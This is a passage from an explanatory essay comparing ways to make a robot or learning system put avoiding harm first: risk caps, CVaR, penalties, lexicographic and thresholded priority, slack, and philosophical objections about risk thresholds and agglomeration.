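| Average of the worst 10% of runs at most 6 | Fast 2%, Careful 98% | 4.12 | 5.1 | 2% |
| At most 6 in every run | Careful | 4 | 5 | 0% |

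The kind of cap also affects how A and B share the gain. If the cap applies to the average, A expects 5.4 and B only 0.6, because Fast benefits mainly A. If it applies to every run, each gets 2. A and B could therefore agree on a cap of 6 and still disagree about whether it should apply to the average or to every run.

Some harms call for a limit at every moment. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares three kinds of constraint: a cap on the total in every run, a rule against entering unsafe states, and a limit at every time step. It mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses for the last kind. A limit of 1 unit per step over six steps keeps the total at 6 or less, but it is stricter than a cap on the total because it would forbid Careful if all 5 units of damage came from cutting through one wall.

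### Safety first, and its link with loss aversion

Economists studied a version of this problem long before robots were trained. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* traces the literature on measuring only the unfavourable side of risk back to the "safety first" rule that A. D. Roy proposed in 1952. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) states that, under this rule, an investor should minimise the probability of a disaster while keeping expected final wealth at or above a disaster level chosen beforehand.

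Roy's rule is closely related to the robot's rule, but it minimises the chance of harm instead of capping it. If A and B call any harm above 6 a disaster, Wait and Careful are equally safe, so Roy's rule can't choose between them without a required average gain. If that gain is 4, the rule selects Careful. If it is 5, the robot has to choose Fast one time in six and Careful otherwise.

Caps on risk are also related to *loss aversion*, the tendency to count a loss for more than a gain of the same size. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, studied an investor who maximises expected profit while keeping the CVaR of the losses below a cap. They showed that this is equivalent to using utility functions with a kink. Above a reference point, each extra euro adds 1 to utility. Below it, each missing euro subtracts

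θ = 1 + λ / (1 − p)

where λ is the multiplier on the cap and 1 − p is the share of worst runs that the cap covers. In their example, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one based on a French stock index. With a cap on the worst 5% of outcomes, θ is 6.6, and with a cap on the worst 1% it is 22. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found a median of 2.25 in people. Changing the level of the cap in the example leaves θ the same, so the number depends on which part of the tail the cap covers and on the available investments. It should not be read as a measure of how much the investor dislikes losses.

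The kink also explains why the robot mostly chooses Careful when the cap is on the worst tenth of runs. That cap works like a penalty of 1.2 on each unit of harm above 5. Careful and Fast then both score 4 and Wait scores 0, so mixing Careful and Fast is optimal. If every unit of harm carried the same penalty, including the first 5, Careful and Fast could never tie for the highest score.

### When no policy meets the cap

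Since waiting does no harm, some policy always meets A and B's cap. But suppose the old pipe leaks, so that Wait does 7 units of harm, and the owners lower the cap to 4. Careful, with 5 units, is now the least harmful option and still exceeds the cap. Each round leaves an excess of at least 1 unit, so the multiplier on harm keeps rising, and eventually the robot chooses Careful every time because the gain hardly affects the score. A designer who saw only the robot's behaviour might think the method had worked. But as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a multiplier that never stops growing often means that the cap can't be met. The owners then have to raise the cap, find a less harmful option or call off the job.

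Rigter and colleagues similarly complain that it can be difficult to choose a cap on CVaR that is achievable and gives the desired degree of caution. They avoid choosing one by first making the CVaR as low as possible and only then reducing the expected cost, which is a form of strict priority.

The cap is an input to the mathematics, which does not determine who should set it. A regulator, an insurer or the owners might do so. The multiplier can help them decide, because it measures the gain from one more unit of permitted harm. When the cap applies to the average, each extra unit of permitted harm adds 1 unit of gain, until the cap reaches 10. When the cap applies to every run, raising it from 6 to 9 adds nothing, but raising it to 10 increases the gain from 4 to 10.

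### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that engineers who train neural networks too often turn firm requirements into penalties with a fixed weight. One reason they give is the same problem that prevented any weight from selecting Careful. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a cap. With any penalty weight, the best x either exceeds the cap or makes sin x zero, using none of what the cap allows.

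Simply adjusting the weight on harm during training doesn't solve this example either, because the process fails to converge. Ramirez and colleagues got the right answer at every cap they tested by damping the changes in the weight. They describe this as equivalent to the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess harm. The same penalty can make Careful the best choice. Suppose the robot must pick one option and loses half the square of any harm above 6. Even with a weight of 0, Fast then scores 10 − 8 = 2, while Careful scores 4 and Wait scores 0. If the robot may toss a coin and the penalty applies to average harm, the gamble still beats Careful, because its average harm is exactly 6 and so incurs no penalty.

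Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties are hard to tune. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, as the Lagrangian method does, 15 came within a point. At the target, this method reached an accuracy of 84%, against 74% for the closest penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In another test, finding the right penalty took seven training runs, where a constrained method needs one, and adjusting the multiplier lengthened a run by about 5% or less.

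The experiments are small, and the argument about accountability may matter more to A and B than the results do. Anyone can check whether the harm stays within a cap of 6, and if the designer later raises the cap to 8, the owners can see that the requirement has changed. Lowering a penalty weight also allows more harm, but the owners can mistake it for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model may stay within a cap on its training data but exceed it on new data, though penalties don't prevent this either. Engineers already use the Lagrangian method on a large scale, including to hold language models to safety thresholds.

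### Keeping to the cap during training

The Lagrangian method allows violations while the system learns. In the example above, the robot chooses Fast three times before it first waits. That is harmless in a simulator but not in a real building.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) offers algorithms that pursue several objectives while staying within several caps throughout. The caps can limit the total harm over a run or the harm at each step. Among the policies within the caps, the algorithms search for one that is Pareto-optimal. A policy that breaks the caps may still beat it on every objective. For example, if Fast gave B a gain of 3, it would beat Careful for both owners, but Careful could still be Pareto-optimal among the policies the cap allows.

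The algorithms use optimistic estimates of the rewards, which encourages exploration, and pessimistic estimates of the costs. They also need a policy that the designers already know to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. Before each run, an algorithm works out the most harm its candidate policy could do, consistent with the data. It then chooses at random between the candidate and the safe policy, with odds that keep the expected harm within the cap. If the safe policy is Wait and the candidate could do up to 10 units of harm, a cap of 6 means running the candidate 60% of the time.

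This is the same gamble as before, and it shows what the paper's "zero constraint violation" means. With high probability, every policy the system runs has an *expected* harm within the cap, but a single run can go far over it. A and B would need a different guarantee to keep every run below 6.

The shortfall from the best safe policy is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of training runs, so four times as many runs halve the bound. The bound also depends on how far the known safe policy's harm is below the cap. If that policy did 5 units of harm instead of none, the margin under a cap of 6 would fall from 6 to 1, and one term of the bound would become 36 times as large. These results are proofs for finite sets of states and actions, without experiments.

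If the designers know a safe policy but not how much harm it causes, the system can first run that policy repeatedly to measure the harm, and the guarantee still holds. If they know only that a safe policy exists, the system has to find one and may exceed the caps while searching. Li and colleagues prove that in that case the total violation stays below a constant, however long training continues.

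## How can a system be told that avoiding harm always comes first?

To use a cap, A and B must choose a number, and the cap doesn't help them pick a policy when every policy exceeds it. They could instead tell the robot to do as little damage as possible and to compare gains only when options are equally harmful. This is called *strict priority*, or *lexicographic order*, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are also ranked this way, and the first law forbids injuring humans.

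To apply the rule, we write each option as a pair of numbers, harm first and then gain, with a minus sign on the harm so that higher is better. Wait is (0, 0), Careful is (−5, 4) and Fast is (−10, 10). Wait has the highest first number, so the robot waits. It would still wait if Careful did only 0.01 units of harm and had a gain of 1,000. Strict priority can also require action. If the old pipe leaks, so that waiting does 7 units of harm, the robot chooses Careful, which does 5.

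### Ignoring harm below a threshold

*Thresholded priority* is less extreme. It stops counting an objective once that objective has reached a set level, and then moves on to the next one. *gTLO* (2022) describes the usual version, which replaces each value Q with min(Q, t), where t is the threshold, and leaves only the last objective without a limit. For the robot, this means that every harm below the threshold counts as if it were equal to the threshold:

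| Harm threshold | Wait counts as | Careful counts as | Fast counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict priority) | 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | Careful |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Fast |

At a threshold of 6, Wait and Careful tie on harm, so the robot picks Careful for its higher gain. Capping harm at 6 in every run gives the same result, but the two rules differ when no option meets the limit. In the building with the leak, a cap of 4 rules out all three options, while with a threshold of 4 the robot picks Careful, the least harmful.

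If the threshold applies to average harm, Careful is again worse than the coin toss between Fast and Wait that was best under an average cap of 6. Under strict priority, no coin toss is better than Wait, because any chance of choosing Fast raises the average harm.

### Utility without continuity

Strict priority breaks continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that together guarantee a single utility scale. The robot ranks Wait above Careful and Careful above Fast, so continuity requires some gamble between Wait and Fast to be exactly as good as Careful. If the chance of Fast is 50%, the gamble has the same average harm as Careful, 5, but a higher average gain, also 5, so it is better. It is also better at any lower chance, because its average harm is below 5, and worse at any higher chance, because its average harm is above 5. No gamble is therefore exactly as good as Careful.

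In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, the person compares gambles by their average on the first utility and uses the next one only to break ties. On a single scale, a designer can choose only the zero and the unit, as with temperature, but lists allow more freedom. A designer can add any multiple of the harm score to the gain score without changing any choice, because the gain score matters only between options with equal harm. Adding the gain score to the harm score would change the choices. Hausner's theorem guarantees that some finite list works, but it does not specify the length.

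### One outcome that nothing can outweigh

Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their *Safety First* axiom, any chance of one disastrous outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without that chance. All four of the usual axioms hold among the safe outcomes.

They prove that a safe outcome then has the utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary value, and the disaster has the utility (−1, 0). The first number of a gamble's average utility is therefore minus the probability of disaster. Suppose the disaster is a tenant's death, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance under Careful and a 1 in 100 chance under Fast, and the value of a safe outcome is its gain. Wait scores (0, 0), Careful (−0.001, 3.996) and Fast (−0.01, 9.9), so the robot waits. If a gas leak made waiting exactly as dangerous as Careful, Wait would score (−0.001,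 0) and the robot would choose Careful.

The axiom allows for only one degree of disaster, so the death of one tenant and the death of ten would both score −1. It also makes even the smallest probability of disaster decisive. Some philosophers object to this because nearly every action carries some risk.

For decisions made step by step, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of *memorylessness*, which requires that past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures. This gives a *lexicographic Markov decision process*, in which each step returns a list of rewards and the agent compares their expected totals in order of priority. When there is a single disaster to avoid, the run ends if it happens, and an earlier gain is multiplied by the chance that the rest of the run stays safe. If the robot earns 4 and then faces a 10% risk of killing someone, the 4 counts as 3.6.

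Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that such a process, if it is finite and discounts every objective, has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting state. A cap on average harm does not guarantee this. When half of the robot's jobs were in an empty shed, the average cap allowed it to choose Fast every time in the building. Under strict priority, the robot chooses Fast in the shed and Wait in the building, however its jobs are divided between them. They attribute the difference to independence, which strict priority satisfies and caps violate. Thresholds on average harm lose this advantage because they produce the same reversals as a cap.

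The theorem does not quite cover the Safety First utility, because the theorem requires harm to be discounted and the Safety First utility counts a disaster in full however late it comes. A designer who discounts harm to meet that requirement gets a robot that will accept a larger risk later to avoid a smaller one now.

### Constraint, penalty or strict priority

Shakerinava and colleagues compare strict priority with the two earlier approaches, using an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost C is the length of the path, and the risk R is the part of it that lies in the unsafe region. The three problems are:

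- Constraint: minimise C while keeping R at or below δ.
- Penalty: minimise C + λR.
- Strict priority: minimise R, and among the paths with the lowest R, minimise C.

In the diagram, the agent goes around the unsafe region under strict priority and takes a shorter path through it under the penalty. The constraint gives either path, depending on δ. At δ = 0, it gives the same path as strict priority if a completely safe path exists. If every path crosses some unsafe ground, no path meets the constraint at δ = 0, but strict priority still selects the safest one.

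This is an illustration rather than an experiment. A large enough penalty for harm can often produce the same choices as strict priority. In the table of three options, a robot with any weight on harm above 1 also chooses Wait. But this depends on which options are available. If a contractor offered a fourth option with a gain of 30 and a harm of 10, a robot with a weight of 1.5 would take it, while one with strict priority would keep waiting. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that strict priority is appropriate only where the objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

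### Learning the order by trial and error

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, adapted *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a system keeps a table with an estimated total future reward for every action in every state. Their *lexicographic Q-learning* keeps one table for each objective. With harm first and gain second, it works like this:

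1. In the present state, compare the actions on harm, and keep those whose estimates are within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. Among these, keep the actions within τ of the best on gain, and pick one of them at random. Now and then, try any action at all, so that the estimates keep improving.
3. Take the action and observe the harm, the gain and the new state.
4. In each table, move the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the new state. In the gain table, "best" covers only the actions that pass the harm test there.
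5. Repeat from the new state.

The restriction in step 4 keeps the gain table from counting gains that the robot can't collect. Suppose a door leads to a room where Fast would have a gain of 10 but the harm test allows only waiting. Without the restriction, the table would give going through the door a value of nearly 10, and the robot would keep doing so even though it could never choose Fast in that room.

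The tolerance is how close two estimates must be to count as a tie. The method needs one because estimates from random experience almost never match exactly, even when the true values do. The tolerance has to be small compared with the differences that matter. With a tolerance of 5 for both objectives, Wait and Careful would tie on harm and then also on gain, so the robot would choose between them at random. A more general version of the method allows a different tolerance for each objective.

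Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that is best in the strict order under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- Either the discount factors are below 1 or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- The steps by which the estimates move shrink over time, but slowly enough for learning to continue. The system must also try every action in every state infinitely often.
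- The tolerance is above zero but below the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state, for every objective.

Skalse and colleagues call the last condition "quite strong" because a designer usually can't know that difference beforehand. If the condition is taken literally, no tolerance satisfies it when two actions do exactly the same harm, because the smallest difference is then zero. Yet strict priority considers the gain only when actions tie exactly on harm. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero difference.

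Shrinking the tolerance towards zero during training might avoid the need to know the difference, but it has to shrink more slowly than the estimates settle. Otherwise the system will treat a real tie as a difference and discard a good action. For a fixed tolerance τ of any size, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that the shortfall on each of the top two objectives eventually falls to at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is 0.1. The guarantee does not cover a third objective, because actions that the tolerance wrongly lets through could be arbitrarily bad for it.

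They also offer a version for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of filling in tables. Like capped training, it uses Lagrange multipliers, but the system sets the limit itself. It first learns how little harm it can do, then improves the gain while holding the harm close to that level. The owners therefore don't need to know in advance how safe the robot can be.

### How the method did against caps

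Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew less than proportionally as they added objectives to randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions. They then compared three versions of their method with three constrained methods, running each algorithm ten times in each simulated environment. Their agents had to minimise the cost (the measure of harm) and then maximise the reward. Among the constrained methods, RCPO and AproPO had a limit on average cost, and AproPO also had a target range for the reward. VaR_AC had to keep the cost under the same limit with at least 95% probability.

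In the first environment, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe zone, and the cost limit was 10. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the priority method based on Q-learning got the most reward, while the two that adjust the policy directly had lower costs and lower rewards.

The second was a grid with a goal, some unsafe squares and a 10% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The limit was 5. The Q-learning version was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward, much as the robot does when it chooses Wait. The other two priority methods were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and got more reward than either.

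In the third, a car had to cross a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and each collision counting as 1 towards a limit of 1. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their methods "fail gracefully" here, because they improve the lower-priority objective when the higher one is too difficult. This is worrying in a rule meant to put safety first, because a system that can't tell which actions are safer will treat them all as equally safe and choose the one with the highest reward.

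The comparison is also not quite equal, because an algorithm with a cost limit of 10 isn't trained to lower its cost from 9 to 2. The results show that strict priority can compete with capped methods, but not that it is reliably safer. The version based on Q-learning used a neural network in these tests, so the convergence proof for tables does not apply to it. None of the priority methods guarantees safety during training.

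### Slack: how much worse the top objective may get

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) calls strict order "too rigid" because it forbids taking a minimal risk for a large saving. The paper introduces *slack*, which is how far the value of a higher objective may fall below its best to improve a lower one. Slack resembles the tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning, but it expresses what people are willing to give up, whereas the tolerance mainly absorbs estimation errors.

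If A and B allow a slack of 5 on harm, the robot may do up to 5 units more harm than the least harmful option would, so it chooses Careful. Unlike a fixed threshold, the limit set by slack depends on the least harm possible. In the building with the leak, that minimum is 5, so the same slack permits 10 units of harm and the robot chooses Fast. With a threshold of 6, it would still choose Careful.

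Small concessions add up over a long job, so Wray and colleagues allow each action to lose only (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the total slack. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a slack of 5, the robot may give up 0.5 per action. Even if it does so at every step forever, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. This limit guards against the worst case and can be too cautious. It would forbid a single action that lost 5 units even if the robot never made another concession, so Wray and colleagues suggest relaxing it in practice.

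The order of objectives can also depend on the situation. In one example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the car puts using those roads first, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it puts travel time first and may allow some slack in travel time to include more roads where it can drive itself.

The same device can put the task first and the harm second. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, used slack on an agent's assigned task to make room for reducing unwanted effects. A longer treatment, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), gives the example of an agent that pushes a box across a room and may dirty a rug on the way. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt. The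 slack is the amount of extra time that is acceptable, and the agent keeps the rug as clean as it can within that limit, so nobody has to convert minutes into the cost of cleaning.

With this order, A and B's robot would start from the highest gain, 10. A slack of 6 allows any option with a gain of at least 4, so the robot chooses Careful, which does less harm than Fast. With any smaller slack, it chooses Fast. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the approach to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it would suit scratched paint better than a burst water main. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) combines the approach with lexicographic Q-learning for side effects that arise when several agents work together.

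### Ties are rare, and estimates are noisy

Strict priority can make the lower objectives irrelevant. If harm varies continuously, two options will almost never do exactly the same amount, so the system will make nearly every choice on harm alone. A robot with two routes to the boiler might always take the one that causes a millionth of a unit less wear on the floor, even if the other would save an hour. In practice, the system therefore needs some tolerance for small differences in harm, even if its owners want avoiding harm to come first.

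*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for robots whose movements vary continuously. For each higher objective, the method finds the set of actions that are close enough to the best, called the *action indifference space*. Training also rewards variety in the agent's actions, to find as many acceptable ones as possible. The agent may pursue lower objectives using only the actions in this set, and any action outside it gets a value of minus infinity. With a tolerance of 5 on harm, the actions Wait, Careful and Fast score 0, 4 and −∞.

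Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a priority order into a single reward. Their method is consistent with the result that no single number can represent strict priority, because it uses a tolerance and an infinite penalty, while ordinary rewards are finite.

Other researchers have enforced the order in different ways. *LPPG-RL* (2025) searches for changes to a policy that respect all the higher-priority objectives at once, and works with continuous actions. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety before reward in offline learning, where a system learns from recorded data instead of by acting.

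Thresholds can also fail when a job takes several steps, because they may not count harm already done. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a method from Gábor and colleagues (1998) that applies a threshold to the estimates in each state, which cover only what is still to come. Suppose the threshold is 6, and draining the old pipe unavoidably does 5 units of damage before the robot reaches its three options. Careful will do another 5 units, which is below 6, so the robot chooses it and the total comes to 10, whereas waiting would have kept it at 5.

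Ordinary Q-learning relies on the *Bellman optimality equation*, under which the best plan from any state is a best action now followed by a best plan from the next state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this equation fails for thresholded orders, so thresholded Q-learning lacks the usual guarantees. Including the running total of harm in the state would fix the pipe example but make the problem larger.

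Errors in the value estimates cause further trouble. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of choosing actions based on lexicographic order, in agents that had to do a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. They found a previously unreported problem caused by the interaction between noisy value estimates and nonlinear rules for choosing actions.

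Noise during training might make the robot's estimate of the harm from Careful vary between 4.5 and 6.5, because some runs go better than others. Under a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on harm, the score for Careful would vary only between 0.75 and 1.75. With a threshold of 6, the robot would switch from Careful to Wait whenever the estimate rose above 6, although nothing in the building had changed.

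A tolerance of 1 unit would prevent this switching, but the robot would also ignore real differences in harm of up to 1 unit. A penalty that rises more and more steeply with harm would avoid the sudden switch, but a large enough gain could then outweigh some harm.

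## Does strict priority survive uncertainty about harm?

Strict priority is easiest to follow when the robot knows how much harm each option will do, but often it will know only the probabilities. Any repair has some chance of killing a tenant, and so does not repairing. If A and B forbid everything that might kill someone, they forbid every option, including waiting. If they adopt the Safety First axiom instead, the robot will wait whenever waiting is even slightly safer than working, however badly the tenants need the repair.

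Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's picture of people who follow such a rule, huddled in a corner, "not daring to move, trying not to breathe too loudly". The obvious remedy is to count only risks above a set probability. This resembles thresholded priority, except that the threshold applies to the chance of a harm rather than its size.

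### Two skiers and ten repairs

The best-known objection to such a threshold comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier heading down a slope will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A woman with a rifle can save them only by shooting him. She believes that she ought to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but that she must never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits. She can't tell whether the skier knows what he is doing.

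Suppose she may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%. She puts it at 9%, so she may shoot. Now add a second skier on another path, who threatens ten other people and also has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. She may shoot him too. But if she shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is above her threshold. In Tarsney's retelling of the case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, she is also a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet. Her theory seems to forbid that single shot but allow two separate shots with the same result.

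The robot faces the same difficulty. Suppose A and B allow any useful repair with less than a 1% chance of killing a tenant, and the robot has ten to do, each with an independent 0.9% chance. Every repair is allowed, but the chance that at least one of the ten kills someone is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%. Even two repairs together carry a 1.8% risk. Philosophers call this the *agglomeration* objection, because acts that are permissible individually can be impermissible when taken together.

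### Huemer's argument against all strict priorities

Jackson and Smith aimed at moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to any theory in which one consideration outweighs every amount of another. This covers John Stuart Mill's view, on the usual reading, that no quantity of sensory pleasure equals intellectual pleasure. The argument runs as follows:

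1. If an act is certain to have some feature, such as killing an innocent person, the reason against it outweighs any amount of some lesser good.
2. In practice, an act has only a probability p of having that feature, so the theory must specify the values of p at which the reason still outweighs everything else.
3. If it does so whenever p is above 0, the theory forbids almost everything. Any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten.
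4. If it does so only when p is 1, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
5. If it does so only when p is above some threshold between 0 and 1, two acts can each be right whatever happens with the other, while doing both is wrong.

The last result violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do X whether or not you do Y, and right to do Y whether or not you do X, then it is right to do both. A bomb disposal expert might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The principle doesn't apply to this case, because cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone.

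Huemer illustrates the argument with criminal trials instead of skiers, because many absolutists would allow someone to kill an innocent person who threatens other people's lives. Far more of them agree that courts must not punish the innocent. If courts required certainty, they could never convict anyone. With any lower standard, a large enough system will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

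His own solution gives up strict priority. If a death that is certain counts as a loss of W, a probability p of a death counts as a loss of p × W. Suppose A and B set W at 1,000 units of gain. Each repair then carries an expected loss of 9 units, so a repair that gains 10 is worth doing, and so are ten such repairs, which gain 100 against an expected loss of 90. This avoids the agglomeration objection, but it is a weighted sum again, so the robot would kill a tenant for certain to gain 1,001 units.

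Replacing strict priority with weighting by probability doesn't prevent remote possibilities from controlling a decision. Barrington recounts the story of a mugger who promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for his wallet. If the promise is big enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however little Pascal believes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the influence of tiny probabilities with enormous stakes as a difficulty for both consequentialists and their opponents.

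### Counting risk by sequence or by person

A defender of the threshold can reply that it applies to whole sequences of acts. Once the robot has done one repair at 0.9%, a second would take the total above 1%, so the second is no longer permissible. This satisfies the Two Rights principle, since whether each repair is right depends on whether the robot does the other.

Huemer replies that this fails for policies covering many acts. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%. After a million convictions at that level, they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent, so the rule would forbid even this cautious system. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof must rise with each trial in the country. If only a jury's own verdicts count, then with a 5% threshold, one jury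 might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it once convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

Another reply sets the threshold for each potential victim. If the ten repairs are in ten flats and each endangers a different tenant, nobody faces a risk above 0.9% and the robot may do them all. The objection remains if all ten endanger the same tenant. Huemer also describes a soldier in a just war with three ways to end it, each of which would save far more lives than it costs:

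- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent civilians.
- He can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

With a 10% threshold per person, the rule forbids only the first, because no resident of the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of dying. I think this rules out using a per-person threshold as the only limit, though it could still be useful alongside a limit on the total.

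A third reply restricts the absolute ban to *intended* harm, since people usually know what they intend even when they can't predict the results. But the woman with the rifle intends to kill the skier and doesn't know whether he is innocent, so she still needs a rule for how sure she has to be.

### Ignoring small chances

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that decision theory offers ways to keep strict priorities in risky situations. As Barrington describes the proposal, the agent ignores any possibility less probable than some threshold and applies strict priority to the rest. With a threshold of 10%, the woman ignores the 9% chance that one skier is innocent and shoots him to save the ten. With a threshold of 1%, the robot ignores the 0.9% risk and does the repair.

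When we consider both skiers or all ten repairs together, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The chance that at least one skier is innocent is 17%, which is too high to ignore. But we can split it into three cases: only the first is innocent (8.2%), only the second is innocent (8.2%), or both are (0.8%). All three are below 10%, so she could ignore each one and shoot both skiers. We can likewise split the robot's 8.6% risk into cases such as "only the third repair kills someone", which has a 0.83% chance.

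Barrington illustrates this objection with two military commanders testing identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. Both commanders ignore chances below 0.3%. If the first missile strays, it would hit a building with 100 civilians, so that commander may not test it. If the second strays, it would hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, with equal probability. Each accident then has only a 0.2% chance, so the second commander may go ahead. The rule also gives the robot no reason to prefer a repair method with a 0.1% risk to an otherwise identical one with a 0.9% risk, because the robot ignores both risks.

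In a later article, Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, accepts part of the critics' case. The article proves that a theory can't satisfy all four of the following conditions if its absolute prohibitions depend only on the act itself:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It permits some acts that might violate a prohibition.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to violate one.
- It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts in equivalent situations, including when one description treats them as a series and another as a single act.

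The proof covers thresholds on expected harm or its variability as well as on probability. Lee-Stronach responds by letting the verdict also depend on the alternatives. For example, a theory could forbid any act that does not minimize the most serious kind of wrong. Under that theory, the woman shoots neither skier if holding fire does not count as killing, and the robot does none of the ten repairs if waiting is the safest option. These verdicts are consistent, but the smallest difference in risk can again determine the verdict.

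Barrington also describes a rule that Lee-Stronach developed with Seth Lazar, which uses ordinary expected value but caps the total value of lesser goods. Suppose a death counts as −1,000 and all gains together can never be worth more than 10. No gain can then justify a risk of death above 1%. One repair has an expected loss of 9 and may be worth doing, but two have an expected loss of 18, which exceeds the cap. Similarly, if the value of saving lives is capped at 100, the woman may shoot one skier, for an expected loss of 90, but not both, for an expected loss of 180.

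The drawback is that further benefits add almost no value near the ceiling. In Barrington's example, a charity president will save five million lives just by getting to work. He can save one more life on the way by taking a car that costs a dollar more to drive. If the value of saving lives is already close to its ceiling, under the rule he should keep the dollar.

### Where a threshold could come from

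Critics also ask why any particular threshold should be the right one, since it seems odd to accept a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbid a 28% chance. Tarsney answers with *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but before the flip, the first has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2.

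In Tarsney's main example, a man has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary outcome, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary outcome. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

| Chance of a promise | Option | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 20 | Keeps a promise |
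|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Paint | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Game | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 49% | Paint | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | Game | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as good in every column and better in two, so it dominates. At 49%, the game has the better chance of being worth at least 20, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly 50% in this simple case. It falls to 40% if the man's team has a one in three chance of losing, which would spoil the game for him.

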